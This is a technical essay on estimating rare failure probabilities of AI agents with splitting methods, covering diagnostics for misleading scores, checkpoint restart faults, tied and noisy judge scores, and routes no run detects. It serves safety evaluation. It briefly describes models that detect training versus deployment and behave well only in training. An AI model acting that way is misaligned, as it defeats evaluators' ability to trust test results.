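Changing the number of trajectories per run can reveal a hidden route if the evaluator checks the median estimate as well as the mean. In the constructed example, the median rises from 1 in 100,000 with 100 trajectories to 11 in 100,000 with 1,000, because most of the larger runs include the hidden route. The true mean is the same in both cases, so a median that keeps rising with the size of the run is a warning. Rolland and Simonnet saw a similar trend in crossing times. Under the horizontal score, larger runs found more of the slow crossings through the upper channel.

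For the same total number of trajectories, Bréhier and colleagues prefer many small runs to a few large ones because small runs are easy to do in parallel. This assumes that the variance depends only on the total, which holds in the ideal case when the numbers of trajectories are large. Many small runs also give more independent estimates to compare. A sensible plan is to use most of the trajectories in small runs and the rest in a few large ones, to see whether the median changes.

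Only a change of score tests the ranking itself.

### One route or two

In the second experiment by Bréhier and colleagues, the horizontal score fluctuated far more than three other scores, but only when two routes connected the wells. The wells were at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and were connected either by a single pass at the origin or by two passes, one on each side of it. The other three scores were the distance from the first well, the closeness to the second, and the average of the horizontal and vertical positions.

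With a single pass, the intervals of all four scores overlapped at every temperature tested.

The two passes are at about (0.45, −0.45) and (−0.45, 0.45). The landscape is symmetric, so each route carries half of the probability, and a particle on either pass has an even chance of reaching the second well. But the horizontal score is 0.45 at the first pass and −0.45 at the second, so it ranks particles on the second route too low until late in their journey. The other three scores each have the same value at both passes.

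The larger fluctuations appeared with 10, 100 and 1,000 trajectories per run, and when the algorithm replaced more than one trajectory per round. Someone who varied only these settings could have found that the horizontal score was noisy, but would have needed another score to learn that the noise was avoidable.

### Estimates by route

When two scores disagree, estimating each route separately can show where the problem is. The evaluator sorts each run's failed trajectories by route and divides the run's estimate among the routes according to their share of those failures. A run with no failures by a route contributes zero to that route's mean. These estimates are also right on average under any score, and they require no new model calls.

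Bréhier and colleagues did this for the two channels. The table gives their means with 95% intervals, in crossings per billion.

| Temperature | Lower channel, distance score | Lower channel, horizontal score | Upper channel, distance score | Upper channel, horizontal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmest | 0.52 ± 0.03 | 0.54 ± 0.03 | 1.2 ± 0.02 | 1.9 ± 1.8 |
| Middle | 0.091 ± 0.005 | 0.083 ± 0.004 | 0.23 ± 0.004 | 0.52 ± 0.39 |
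| Coldest | 0.016 ± 0.002 | 0.018 ± 0.001 | 0.046 ± 0.001 | 0.050 ± 0.035 |

For the lower channel, the scores agree closely and are about equally precise. For the upper channel, the intervals under the horizontal score are very wide. The running mean of the total under the horizontal score jumped at the same runs as that of its upper-channel part. The problem is therefore how that score handles the upper channel, and its estimate for the lower channel is usable.

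The earlier table, which sorted whole runs by channel, can't be used for this comparison. The score influences which runs end up in each group, so the group means don't have to agree between scores.

A breakdown by route can also show that both scores are incomplete. Suppose the agent in the constructed example makes its mistake in two steps. It skips reading the server's name 3% of the time, and then, one time in 30, it finds the password and mistakes the live database for a test copy. A second score uses these two steps as its first levels. About 92% of runs find the hidden route with this score, compared with 10% with the original. But an agent on the visible route has read the server's name, so it never reaches the second score's first level.

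| Typical estimate, per 100,000 | Visible route | Hidden route | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second score | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Truth | 1 | 10 | 11 |

Here the evaluator can use the original score to estimate the probability of failure by the visible route, use the second score for the hidden route, and add the two estimates. This works if the routes don't overlap and together cover every failure. The evaluator should choose which score to use for each route before making the final runs. Choosing the score with the narrower interval afterwards would favor one that misses the route, because runs that never find a route all estimate its probability as zero, which gives an interval of zero width.

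When nobody knows what the routes are, it helps to compare the failures themselves. In Rolland and Simonnet's work, the most striking effect of the choice of score was on how long the successful trajectories took. At low temperatures, the horizontal score selected quick crossings, while the other two scores also produced very slow ones. For an agent, one could compare the number of steps, the commands used and the reasons given in the transcript. If failures take about 12 steps under one score and about 40 under another, they probably followed different routes, even if the total estimates agree.

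### Comparing a handful of runs

It is difficult to get a reliable interval from only ten runs per score. In the constructed example, suppose one set of runs misses the hidden route and the other finds it once. The first set has a mean of 1 per 100,000, with an interval from 0.6 to 1.4 per 100,000. The second has a mean of 11 per 100,000, with an interval from about −9 to 31 per 100,000. The lower limit is impossible because a probability can't be negative, and the intervals overlap even though the means differ by a factor of 11. Overlap is therefore weak evidence that two scores agree unless both intervals are narrow.

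The rule can also miss a real difference between two precise estimates. If two equally wide 95% intervals just touch, the means are about 2.8 standard errors apart, and a gap that large would occur by chance only about 0.6% of the time. In the table of channel estimates, the two values for the lower channel at the middle temperature have overlapping intervals but are about 2.5 standard errors apart. One such gap among six comparisons is not very worrying, but calculating the difference and its standard error is better than judging by eye.

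Mostofian and Zuckerman (2018), in *Statistical uncertainty analysis for small-sample, high log-variance data*, looked for better intervals for this kind of data. They had 15 and 13 independent estimates of how fast two proteins fold, from weighted ensemble simulations. Within each set, the estimates differed by at least 20 orders of magnitude. They compared two methods:

- The ordinary bootstrap draws a new sample of the same size from the estimates, with replacement, and takes its mean. It does this thousands of times and cuts off the lowest and highest 2.5% of the means.
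- The Bayesian bootstrap keeps all the estimates but gives them random weights that add up to one. To get weights for n estimates, it places n − 1 random points between 0 and 1 and uses the lengths of the n gaps.

The difference between the ordinary and Bayesian intervals matters when one large estimate dominates. If four runs give 0 and one gives 1, about a third of the ordinary resamples don't contain the 1, so the ordinary interval starts at zero. The Bayesian interval runs from about 0.006 to 0.60. For the set of ten runs in the constructed example where the hidden route appears once, the Bayesian interval is roughly 1 to 35 in 100,000.

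Neither method can make up for a large value that the runs missed. On the protein data, the upper limit of the nominal 95% interval fell below the true mean about a third of the time with both methods, instead of the intended 2.5%. The Bayesian interval also lay entirely above the true mean about 7% of the time, so it contained the mean in only about 60% of cases. Even this coverage may be optimistic, because Mostofian and Zuckerman treated the observed estimates as the complete distribution, and real simulations could produce larger ones. They suggest the Bayesian version when the base-10 logarithms of the estimates have a standard deviation above one.

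Comparing the logarithms of the estimates reduces skew, but the logarithm of zero is undefined, and dropping or replacing the zeros distorts the result. Suppose four runs give 0, 0, 0 and 4 in 100,000, so the mean is 1 in 100,000. Dropping the zeros gives 4 in 100,000. Replacing each zero with one in a billion and averaging the logarithms gives about 1.4 in 100 million, while replacing it with one in a trillion gives about 8 in 100 billion. The result depends almost entirely on which replacement value the evaluator happens to choose. A logarithmic axis is fine for a plot if the evaluator averages the raw estimates first.

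Combining the two sets can also mislead. The usual method weights each measurement by the inverse of its variance, so the set that missed the route gets more weight because its variance is small. In the constructed example, this gives 1.0 in 100,000, the same as ignoring the second set. The plain mean of all 20 runs is 6 in 100,000, much closer to the true value of 11. If the runs differ in size, the evaluator can weight them by their number of starting trajectories, which doesn't depend on the results.

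A single large estimate among 20 runs is also almost no evidence of which score is better, because it could just as easily have appeared under the other score. But if six of ten runs find the route under one score and none of ten do under the other, chance is an unlikely explanation. If runs were equally likely to find the route under both scores, a difference that large would occur only about 1% of the time.

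The scores may also differ in spread while their means agree. In Liu and colleagues' toxic-story experiment, the usual intervals for the classifier-only score and the best hybrid overlap substantially, even though the variances differ greatly.

### Why the higher estimate often deserves more weight

An estimate that is never negative and is right on average can't often be far too high. The chance that it is at least 20 times the true probability is at most 5%, since otherwise those cases alone would raise the average above the true probability. No similar bound applies to underestimates, as apparent bias shows.

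*Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams, 2015) applies this asymmetry to a statistical problem, calculating how probable a model makes the data. The paper treats estimates from sequential Monte Carlo, the family of algorithms that includes splitting, as lower bounds that hold with high probability on a logarithmic scale. It gets matching upper bounds by running the algorithm in reverse from an exact sample of the target distribution. For an agent, that sample would be a real failure, drawn with the right probability. Splitting is used when such samples are hard to get, and an agent's steps can't be run in reverse, so in practice only the lower bound is available.

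*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends the limit on overestimates to every level of an adaptive run. Under the paper's assumption that the survival fractions are not too high on average, the chance that the running estimate is ever 20 times too high is still at most 5%. An evaluator can therefore stop the run early without losing the guarantee.

The guarantee is weak, however. A mean of 11 in 100,000 shows with 95% confidence only that the true probability is at least 0.55 in 100,000, which doesn't rule out the other set's estimate of 1 in 100,000. The main reason to prefer the higher estimate usually comes from the trajectories. If its failures are genuine and came by a route that the other runs never found, the lower estimate is incomplete.

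The higher estimate can also be wrong. This happened in the two-channel experiment with the closeness score's mean at the coldest of the three main settings. The argument also doesn't apply to methods that are biased upwards. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* describes a method that splits a model's internal activations into two parts and recombines them as if they were independent. This method avoids estimates of zero but tends to overestimate the rarest events. When such a method gives the higher estimate, its bias may be the only reason.

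### Choosing scores for an agent

Two scores are most useful as a check on each other if they are unlikely to be wrong about the same trajectories. Asking two judge models to rate the same transcript probably isn't enough, since neither can rate what the transcript leaves out. It is better to use different inputs:

- A judge model's rating of the transcript can reflect stated plans and errors of reasoning. In the constructed example, it may rank the mistaken agent low because clearing out a test copy sounds routine.
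- A score based on the state of the environment can count permissions, open connections and changed files. It registers write access to the live database whatever the agent believes, but it may not move until the agent acts.
- A score based on the model's internal representations may pick up a difference before the agent writes or does anything. It requires access to the model's activations, and a pattern that predicts one kind of failure may not predict another.

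A fourth score could compare the database the agent says it is working on with the one it is connected to. This would distinguish the hidden route from the visible one, which none of the other three scores is certain to do.

Before starting new runs, the evaluator can apply both scores to the saved checkpoints of an old run and compare the rankings. If the rankings are nearly identical, a second set of runs will mostly repeat the first. The comparison should include the trajectories that the first score dropped, because a hidden route is most likely to be among them.

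A score trained on the first score's runs is a poor independent check, because if those runs contain only one route, the new score has no examples of any other. It may well still be a better score. In *Automated adaptive multilevel splitting*, Menesch, Taimre and Vaisman start with an easy version of a problem, then make the event rarer in rounds and learn a new score from each round's runs. On three test systems with up to ten dimensions, the learned scores generally beat a plain distance score for the rarer events, although learning became harder in higher dimensions.

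Some evidence suggests that a good score for one task can be a bad one for another. Wang and colleagues built several scores from the internal states of neural networks. The one that worked best for misread handwritten digits did worse on attempts to get a language model to break its rules. A different score came within 2.6% of the reference probabilities on average, though those references were uncertain by about 28%.

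They also propose a way to choose a score without a reference probability. It measures how far the score's distribution on harmless examples differs from its distribution on failures, and penalises harmless examples with high scores. This measure put six families of scores in much the same order as their actual errors did, with a rank correlation of 0.83. With so few families, that correlation just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary. The method also needs labelled failures, which are scarce.

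No published work seems to compare splitting estimates for a multi-step agent under two different scores. Even *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), which uses importance sampling, covers only single questions to models that don't reason before answering and leaves agents to future work.

An evaluator can test a disagreement by taking 20 checkpoints that the first score ranks high and the second ranks low, and 20 that the first ranks low and the second ranks high. The evaluator then starts 50 continuations from each checkpoint and counts how many reach a later milestone that doesn't depend on either score, such as opening a connection with permission to delete. This takes 2,000 continuations, about as many as two runs of the maintenance example's first stage. If the group that the first score ranked low reaches the milestone more often, selection by that score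 has been discarding the wrong trajectories, and reading those 20 records is the quickest way to find out why.

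## Which warnings come from the agent set-up and not from the score?

A splitting run can lose ancestors, stall between levels or contradict other runs even with an excellent score, because the fault may lie in the software that saves and restarts the agent. The diagnostics so far assume that a copy starts in exactly the state its original was in and then continues with fresh randomness. The unbiasedness proof by Bréhier and colleagues requires each new draw to be independent of everything drawn before it, including in earlier rounds. Restoring the exact state is difficult because an agent's state is spread over a transcript, files, running programs and servers that may belong to someone else.

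### Faults in restarting

Suppose a checkpoint saves the transcript and the files but not the agent's open database session. The transcript shows a successful login, but the restarted agent's next command returns an error. If this halves the chance of reaching each later level, a run with five levels restarts four times and gives an estimate 16 times too low. Every run has the same fault, so their estimates agree with each other.

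*Belayer* (2026), a system for recovering from crashes while training agents, shows what a complete checkpoint involves. It saves the model's context together with the container, the isolated environment that holds the agent's files and programs. It never takes a snapshot while an action is running, and it always restores into a fresh container. If a snapshot times out, Belayer stops taking them, typically for 20 seconds. In training, a missed snapshot means repeating some work at most. But a splitting program that dropped every trajectory without a snapshot would bias the estimate, especially if dangerous trajectories run more processes and are harder to save. A container snapshot leaves out anything on another machine.

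Copies can also affect one another through shared resources. If all the copies of a checkpoint use the same test database, the first to delete a table changes what the others find. Some may count as failures without having done anything, and others may have nothing left to delete.

Cached replies make copies identical. Some evaluation programs store a model's replies and reuse them when a request is repeated. Copies of one checkpoint begin with the same request, so they get the same reply, run the same command and send the same next request. Storing only the intermediate computation for shared text is harmless, because the model still samples a new reply.

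Fixed seeds have the same effect. A seed is the number a program uses to generate its random choices, and a faithful snapshot of a running program includes the state of its random number generator. A more faithful snapshot can therefore make this problem worse, unless the splitting program reseeds each copy.

If copies of a trajectory all continue identically, ten of them provide no more information than one. With 100 trajectories per stage and survival fractions of 0.1, about ten trajectories pass the first level, and their 100 copies produce only ten different continuations. About one of those passes the second level. The run is then equivalent to plain simulation with 100 trajectories. For a failure with a probability of one in 100,000, about 99.9% of such runs go extinct, and the rest give an estimate of about 0.01, which is a thousand times too high.

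This fault is easy to mistake for a bad score, because the members of each family succeed or fail together. If one family has ten successes and nine families have none, the same-level test gives a chi-square of 100, against a limit of 17.

Outside services can also change between branches. A website may change, a login token may expire, or a service may refuse requests because the copies have sent too many.

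| Fault | Surviving ancestors | Survival fractions | Agreement between runs | Quick check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot omits part of the state | Too few, if only some families needed the missing part | Too low after each restart | Runs agree on a wrong value | Run the same read-only commands before saving and after restoring |
| Copies share state | One family may dominate | Too high or too low, depending on what earlier copies changed | Poor, because the order of execution matters | Change a file in one copy and look for the change in another |
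| Cached replies | About one after two levels, where a sound run of this size keeps about seven | Erratic, then zero | Mostly zeros, or exact repeats if runs share the cache | Restart one checkpoint 20 times and compare the replies |
| Fixed seeds | As for cached replies | As for cached replies | Mostly zeros, or exact repeats if runs share seeds | Log every seed and search for duplicates |
| Changing services | Usually normal, but low if an outage hit some families | Depend on when the stage ran | Good within a day, poor between days | Repeat one stage from the same checkpoints on another day |

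Each of these checks looks for one particular fault, but you can also test for restart faults without knowing what they might be. In adaptive splitting, the original keeps its own continuation and the copy gets a new one. Bréhier and colleagues prove that, given everything up to the level where the two separate, both continuations have the same probability distribution. Leaving ties aside, the copy should therefore reach a higher maximum score than its original about half the time. With 400 pairs from different originals, the share of copies that do so should usually fall between 45% and 55%. If it is only 35%, restarting is probably holding the copies back. A bad score can't explain this, since the result holds for any score.

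With fixed levels, the evaluator can let some trajectories continue past a level without interruption and also restart a copy of each from its checkpoint. If restarting lowers the chance of reaching the next level from 10% to 5%, about 500 such pairs would usually reveal the drop.

The dropped trajectories provide another check if the program keeps each one's record and the weight it had when the algorithm dropped it. Bréhier and colleagues prove that the weighted records of all trajectories, dropped and surviving, together give the right answer on average for any event, not just the failure. The evaluator can therefore use them to estimate something that plain runs can also measure, such as how often the agent logs in and then checks the server's name. If the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the restarts or the code are faulty.

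### Tied scores

Judge models often rate danger in whole numbers, for example from 0 to 10, which gives many trajectories the same score. Code that mishandles ties can then make the estimate far too low, as it did in the one-dimensional experiment by Bréhier and colleagues.

In that experiment, a particle starts at 1 and drifts downwards while it receives random kicks. The rare event is that it rises past 1.9 before it falls below 0.1. In one dimension, position ranks the particle's states perfectly, so the score can't be responsible for the errors. These are the averages at two temperatures, each over six million runs of 100 trajectories:

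| Program | Warmer setting, per 10,000 | Colder setting, per trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.6 | 120 |
| Replaces exactly one trajectory per round, even if several tie | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Also lets copies branch from a point exactly at the level | 3.3 | 60 |

Bréhier and colleagues explain the low values by the extra rounds that the faulty programs need, since every round lowers the estimate. But mishandled ties can also raise an estimate. If 90 of 100 trajectories tie for last place, the survival fraction is 0.10, but a program that replaces the 90 one at a time and multiplies the estimate by 0.99 for each gets 0.40. The direction of the error isn't obvious, so an evaluator who finds such a mistake should repeat the run with corrected code.

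Once the level is set, the correct rule for a run with n trajectories is:

1. Drop every trajectory whose maximum score is at or below the level, even if there are more of them than planned.
2. Copy only trajectories that rose strictly above the level, and start each copy from the original's first step above it.
3. Multiply the estimate by (n − K)/n, where K is the number of trajectories actually dropped.

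A whole-number score can also make a successful run look extinct. If a judge rates danger from 0 to 10, a successful run can end with every trajectory tied at 10, and a program that returns zero whenever all the trajectories tie would return zero for that run. To prevent this, the evaluator can set the top level between 9 and 10, and have the program count the failures among the final trajectories before it declares the run extinct.

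A random walk that starts at 1 and moves up one step with probability 0.2 or down one step with probability 0.8 is a good test of the code. Its chance of reaching 10 before 0 is 3/(4^10 − 1), or about 2.9 in a million. Position is an ideal score for this walk and ties are very common, so if the estimates from many runs average to something else, the program is wrong.

Ties can also affect methods that don't copy trajectories. Eshra and colleagues use a method called RareTrap to study extremely long or repetitive answers. It turns each point in a continuous space into a prompt by choosing the nearest tokens, so neighbouring points can give the same prompt. The model always picks its most likely next token, so the same prompt gives the same answer and the same score. If the preset survival fraction were 0.1 but ties let 25 of 100 samples pass, the estimate would still use 0.1 instead of 0.25,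 making it 2.5 times too low at that level.

### Noisy judges

A judge model may give the same transcript a 4 on one call and a 6 on the next. You can measure this noise by having the judge score each of 100 unfinished trajectories from around one level five times, in separate calls with caching off. The variance among a trajectory's five scores is noise. The variance among the trajectories' average scores, minus a fifth of the noise, is the real spread.

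Suppose the noise and the real spread both have a standard deviation of one point, and the algorithm keeps the top 10% of trajectories. The survivors' scores are about 2.5 points above the overall average, but if the judge scores them again, their lead shrinks to about 1.2 points, because half of it was luck. The algorithm has dropped some dangerous trajectories with unlucky scores and copied some harmless ones with lucky scores, just as it would under a bad score. The diagnostics also look the same, with unequal prospects at each level and fewer surviving ancestors than the baseline predicts.

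Averaging several judge calls helps tell the two problems apart. With four calls per step, the survivors' real lead rises from 1.2 to about 1.6 points, compared with about 1.8 for a judge without noise. If chances are still clearly unequal in the same-level test after averaging, the judge's scores probably leave out something about the trajectories, and more calls won't help.

Noise also favours long trajectories, because adaptive splitting ranks each trajectory by its highest score. With one point of noise per score, the largest upward error averages about 1.5 points among 10 scores and about 2.2 points among 40.

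Noise in the score doesn't bias the estimate if the program scores each step once, saves the result and lets copies inherit it, because the saved score is then part of the trajectory's record. If the program instead rescores the shared steps for every copy, a copy may fall below a level it has supposedly passed.

Rescoring the same transcript can't reveal an error that the judge makes every time. A judge that always picks its most likely answer may show no noise even if its scores depend on irrelevant details, such as file names or timestamps. A simple test is to change those details in the transcript and score it again.

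A bigger problem arises if the judge also decides which trajectories count as failures. Suppose the true probability of failure is one in a million, but the judge wrongly flags one harmless trajectory in 10,000. The estimate will then be about 100 times too high on average, and splitting will readily find the false alarms because it selects trajectories with high ratings. It is safer to define failure by the state of the environment, such as whether the live database still exists.

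Where that isn't possible, Wang and colleagues' method, SCARCE, corrects the estimated probability of a flag by multiplying it by the judge's precision (the share of flagged cases that are genuine) and dividing by its recall (the share of genuine cases that it flags). In the example, precision is about 1%, and if the judge flags every real failure, the correction brings the estimate back to one in a million. However, the correction requires labelled examples of real failures, and there are few of these for rare events.

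### Rare-event estimators for language models in 2026

Most of the 2026 estimators for language models avoid restart faults because they work with text, which a program can save and restore exactly. They differ mainly in what they use to guide the search.

One of them builds on *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), which proposes learning a "twist" function that rates unfinished texts by how likely they are to end in the target behaviour. For a yes-or-no failure, a perfect twist would be the ideal score. The paper also gives an upper bound for evaluators who already have an exact sample of the target. *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Wu, Summa and Zheng, 2026) extends the approach. According to *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), this extension trains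 the twist on samples with progressively higher classifier scores.

Levels may matter here, because twisted sampling has trouble with rare events. Liu and colleagues tested it as a baseline for their weighted ensemble method. It returned zero in 12.5% of runs on the toxic-story task and in all five runs on requests about illegal goods, where the reference probability was 0.25%.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses path sampling. The program cuts a finished text at some point, has the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the new version according to a measure such as readability. Yang and colleagues tried this method on events with verified probabilities below about one in 100,000 and found no cases.

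The table compares these two methods with the four that earlier sections introduced.

| Method | What guides the search | Checks reported | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation-space splitting (*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*) | The model's final-layer activations, scored by how near they are to producing a chosen token | An error measure that needs reference probabilities | Single tokens from models with one, two and four layers |
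| SCARCE (Wang and colleagues) | Nearness to known failures in a model's internal representations | A limit on overestimates at every level, and a way to rank scores | Handwritten digits and attempts to make a chatbot break its rules |
| RareTrap (Eshra and colleagues) | The length or repetitiveness of the answer | The prompts and answers found at each level | Single answers from 12 models |
| Iterative unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | A smooth training signal that makes an altered model fail more often | Effective sample size during training | Text from GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2 |
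| Adaptive multilevel twisted sampling | A classifier's score, with rising thresholds | Mainly the error of the final estimate, according to Xun and colleagues | Harmful text |
| Path sampling (Dorman and colleagues) | Readability, or the text's probability under the model | Bootstrap intervals | Short stories from a very small model |

Nobody seems to have tested any of these methods on an agent that takes many steps with tools. Good results on text may not carry over to such agents, partly because several of the methods depend on a graded score. Xun and colleagues left the multilevel twisted method out of their benchmark for this reason. Like Yang and colleagues, they point out that failures often have only a yes-or-no label, and they add that a graded signal needs careful design for each behaviour.

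Nobody seems to have published a splitting run on a tool-using agent either, though some related work comes close. *APPO* (2026) branches an agent's trajectories at selected points, but to train the agent rather than to estimate a failure probability. Its only tools are search and Python, which probably leave less state to restore than a live server would. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues describe their procedure as a kind of multilevel splitting, but it certifies the risk of a whole campaign from states that evaluators prepared. *Belayer* provides the snapshots, but it was built to resume a crashed trajectory, which doesn't require independent copies.

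Before splitting an agent's trajectories, an evaluator could try the same code on a text task with a known answer. Xun and colleagues have released a billion labelled responses from the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B. When asked what "get sandbagged" means, for example, the model mentions a goblin in the first 50 tokens of about 2.4 in 100,000 responses. If many splitting runs on this task don't average to that figure, the evaluator should look for repeated seeds, cached replies or mishandled ties. This test won't reveal faults in saving and restoring tools, because the task doesn't use tools.

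## Which score failures can no check inside the run detect?

If no trajectory enters a route to failure, nothing computed from the run can depend on what happens along that route. This applies to ancestor counts, survival fractions, same-level tests and any future diagnostic.

Suppose two agents behave identically except on one route, where the first always recovers and the second always fails. As long as no trajectory enters that route, both agents produce the same records with the same probabilities. Suppose also that a trajectory can enter the route only near the start of the task, with probability 0.0001, and that the evaluator makes ten runs, each with 100 starting trajectories. At least one trajectory enters the route in only 9.5% of such experiments. Any diagnostic that gives a false alarm for the first agent 5% of the time can therefore give an alarm for the second at most 14.5% of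 the time.

### How much can an unseen route hide?

Let q be the chance that a starting trajectory enters the route. The chance that R runs of N starting trajectories all miss it is (1 − q)^(NR), or about exp(−qNR). This falls to 5% when qNR is about 3, so if none enter it, q can still be as high as 3/(NR) at 95% confidence.

If ten splitting runs of 100 trajectories each never start down a route, that route could still have a probability of up to 0.003. If the route nearly always ends in failure, the estimate may be missing that much failure probability, which is 300 times a reported estimate of 0.00001. Plain sampling gives the same bound without using the score. If 1,000 ordinary runs of the agent contain no failure, the failure probability is below 0.003 with 95% confidence, whatever the routes are. The lower figure of 0.00001 therefore depends on the assumption that the score ranks the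 important routes high early enough.

Splitting does better on routes that branch off from high-scoring trajectories. Suppose only one trajectory in 1,000 reaches the third level, and ten runs have 1,000 copies there in total. If the copies were independent and none entered a route that starts at that level, the route could contribute at most 0.001 × 0.003, or three in a million. The bound is weaker if the copies share history. Splitting has no such advantage on a route that the agent enters while its score is still low, even if the agent enters it late in the task.

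The bound also applies only to the environment the agent ran in. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) discusses models that look for clues about whether they are in training or deployment and behave well only in training. If the sandbox lacks the clue that leads to failure, the chance of reaching that failure in the sandbox is zero, and more runs won't help.

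Wu and Hilton also point out that importance sampling has to find examples of the failure, which makes it at least as hard as searching for them deliberately. The same is true of splitting. Their extreme example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit number. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen hash, but the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. A method that models the agent's internals could therefore estimate the probability of a failure it never sees, but it would need assumptions about those internals instead of about the score. In Wu and Hilton's tests on small language models, such methods did worse than importance sampling.

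### Counterexamples to subset simulation

Engineers have debated this problem for subset simulation, a form of splitting that estimates how often a structure fails. It works with points instead of trajectories, and each point is a set of uncertain quantities, such as loads and material strengths. The score is positive when the structure is safe and reaches zero at failure, so a lower score means the structure is closer to failure. The algorithm keeps the points with the lowest scores and makes small random moves from them to create new points.

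*The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (Breitung, 2017; journal version 2019) constructs several simple scores that mislead the algorithm. The simplest example has two quantities, x and y, each with a standard normal distribution. The structure fails if x is above 4 or y is above 5. The probability that x is above 4 is about 3.2 in 100,000, and the probability that y is above 5 is only about 0.03 in 100,000.

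The score is the lower of two values, one for each direction. The eastward value falls slowly from 0.85 at the centre to 0.5 at x = 3.5, then steeply to zero. The northward value falls steeply from 2.3 to 0.3 at y = 2, then slowly to zero. Where most of the early points are, progress therefore looks fastest towards the north. The shares in this table follow from the normal distribution.

| Score at or below | Reached in the east at x = | Reached in the north at y = | Eastern share of the probability |
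|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.6% |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 60% |
| 0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 99% |

With 500 points per level and a survival fraction of 0.1, the 50 survivors at the second level include an average of only 0.5 points from the eastern region. *Branching Subset Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2022) reports 100 such runs, 77 of which missed that region. A run that misses it can estimate only the northern region's probability, which is about 110 times lower than the total. The mean of all 100 runs was 2.4 in 100,000, so the other 23 must have averaged about 10 in 100,000, which is three times too high, and hardly any single run came close to the true value.

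Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, repeated the experiment 10,000 times with a survival fraction of 0.2. The mean estimate was 3.23 in 100,000, very close to the reference value of 3.19, but a single run was typically off by a factor of 78 (the root-mean-square error of the logarithms, converted back to a factor). With 4,000 points per level, single runs were still typically off by a factor of five.

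More points help less with another of Breitung's functions, which *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2026) considers harder. For this function, the score gets worse between the centre and the main failure region, so it leads hardly any starting points to that region. An agent's trajectory could likewise look safer before it becomes dangerous, for example when the agent moves to what it believes is a test server.

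A further difficulty arises when a score combines several ratings. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness of Subset Simulation to Functional Forms of Limit State Functions*, found that the algorithm's performance can depend on how one writes each component of the score, even if the failures stay the same. One of the co-authors, Siu Kui Au, helped to invent subset simulation. For an agent, suppose the score is the higher of two danger ratings, one for the use of passwords and one for the deletion of files. Doubling the first rating doesn't change its own ranking of trajectories, but it does change which trajectories the combined score keeps. (Breitung gives an example of this effect too, but the formula printed in the paper ranks nearly all points by the likelier failure, so it shouldn't cause the error described.)

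Breitung concluded that users can't tell from the results whether the algorithm went the wrong way, and should apply it only where an external method can verify the answer. With four equally likely failure regions, only nine of 50 runs found all four, and Breitung feared that this would lead to systematic underestimates. That worry didn't hold up when Kanjilal and Bect tested a similar function in 10,000 runs. The mean estimate was 1.52 in a million, against a reference value of 1.33 in a million. Missing some regions didn't lower the total, because the runs gave more weight to the regions they found.

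Most replies to Breitung propose better algorithms. Branching subset simulation divides the space and continues separately in each part. Kinnear and DiazDelaO's 2026 method checks the score halfway between two points and assigns them to different regions if the midpoint scores worse than both. These methods rely on geometry that an agent's trajectories don't have, since there is no midpoint between two transcripts. Breitung's demand for an external check is easier to apply to agents.

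### Plain runs

The external check with the fewest assumptions is to use part of the budget for plain runs, which the score can't influence. The test environment still has to resemble deployment, and the evaluator has to recognise a failure. But it takes about 300,000 plain runs without a failure to confirm that the failure probability is below 0.00001.

Near misses are easier to find than failures. On the hidden route in the constructed example, the agent tries to delete the live database by mistake, and the confirmation prompt stops nine out of ten of these attempts. You need about 30,000 plain runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure by this route, but only 3,000 for the same chance of seeing an attempt.

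A splitting run already contains most of a plain sample, because its starting trajectories are plain runs up to the first level. In the maintenance example, 40 of 1,000 trajectories reached that level, so continuing each of those 40 once to its end would complete a sample of 1,000 plain runs.

Starting more trajectories is also a good use of extra computation. If each of the ten runs in the constructed example had 300 starts and still had 100 trajectories at each later stage, the chance of finding the hidden route would rise from 63% to 95%. The computation would rise from 5,000 to 7,000 partial trajectories.

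### Low-scoring branches

Another option is to keep some trajectories that the score ranks low. The weighted ensemble method of Liu and colleagues does this by keeping at least one text in every occupied bin. But this helps reliably only if the bins separate the hidden route from ordinary trajectories. If the lowest bin has ten places and a trajectory on the hidden route carries 1% of the bin's weight, that trajectory has just under a 10% chance of keeping a place.

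Kanjilal and Bect show how much the choice of bins matters. They divided Breitung's map into two bins in three different ways and gave each bin its own levels. These results are for 500 points per level:

| Division of the map | Mean estimate, per 100,000 | Typical error of one run |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary subset simulation) | 3.23 | factor of 78 |
| Diagonal, with one failure region on each side | 3.61 | factor of 3.2 |
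| Northern and southern halves | 3.74 | factor of 3.2 |
| Western and eastern halves | 3.51 | factor of 76 |

The last division fails because the eastern half contains the main failure region and half of the northern one, so the same competition happens inside one bin. Kanjilal and Bect suggest that experts who have an idea of how a system fails can choose the bins. For an agent, the bins could depend on which server it is connected to or which tools it has used.

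Extra bins also take points away from the rest of the run. On the function with four equal regions, using four bins raised the relative standard deviation from about 100% to 145% with 1,000 points per level.

### Planted failures

An evaluator can also plant a failure whose probability is known and see whether the score helps find it. No published work seems to have tried this with splitting, so the following procedure is only a suggestion.

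At the start of each trajectory, a program has a 5% chance of renaming the live database so that it looks like a test copy. The evaluator first makes 200 plain runs with the changed name. If 20 of them end in deletion, the planted route has a probability of about 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.005.

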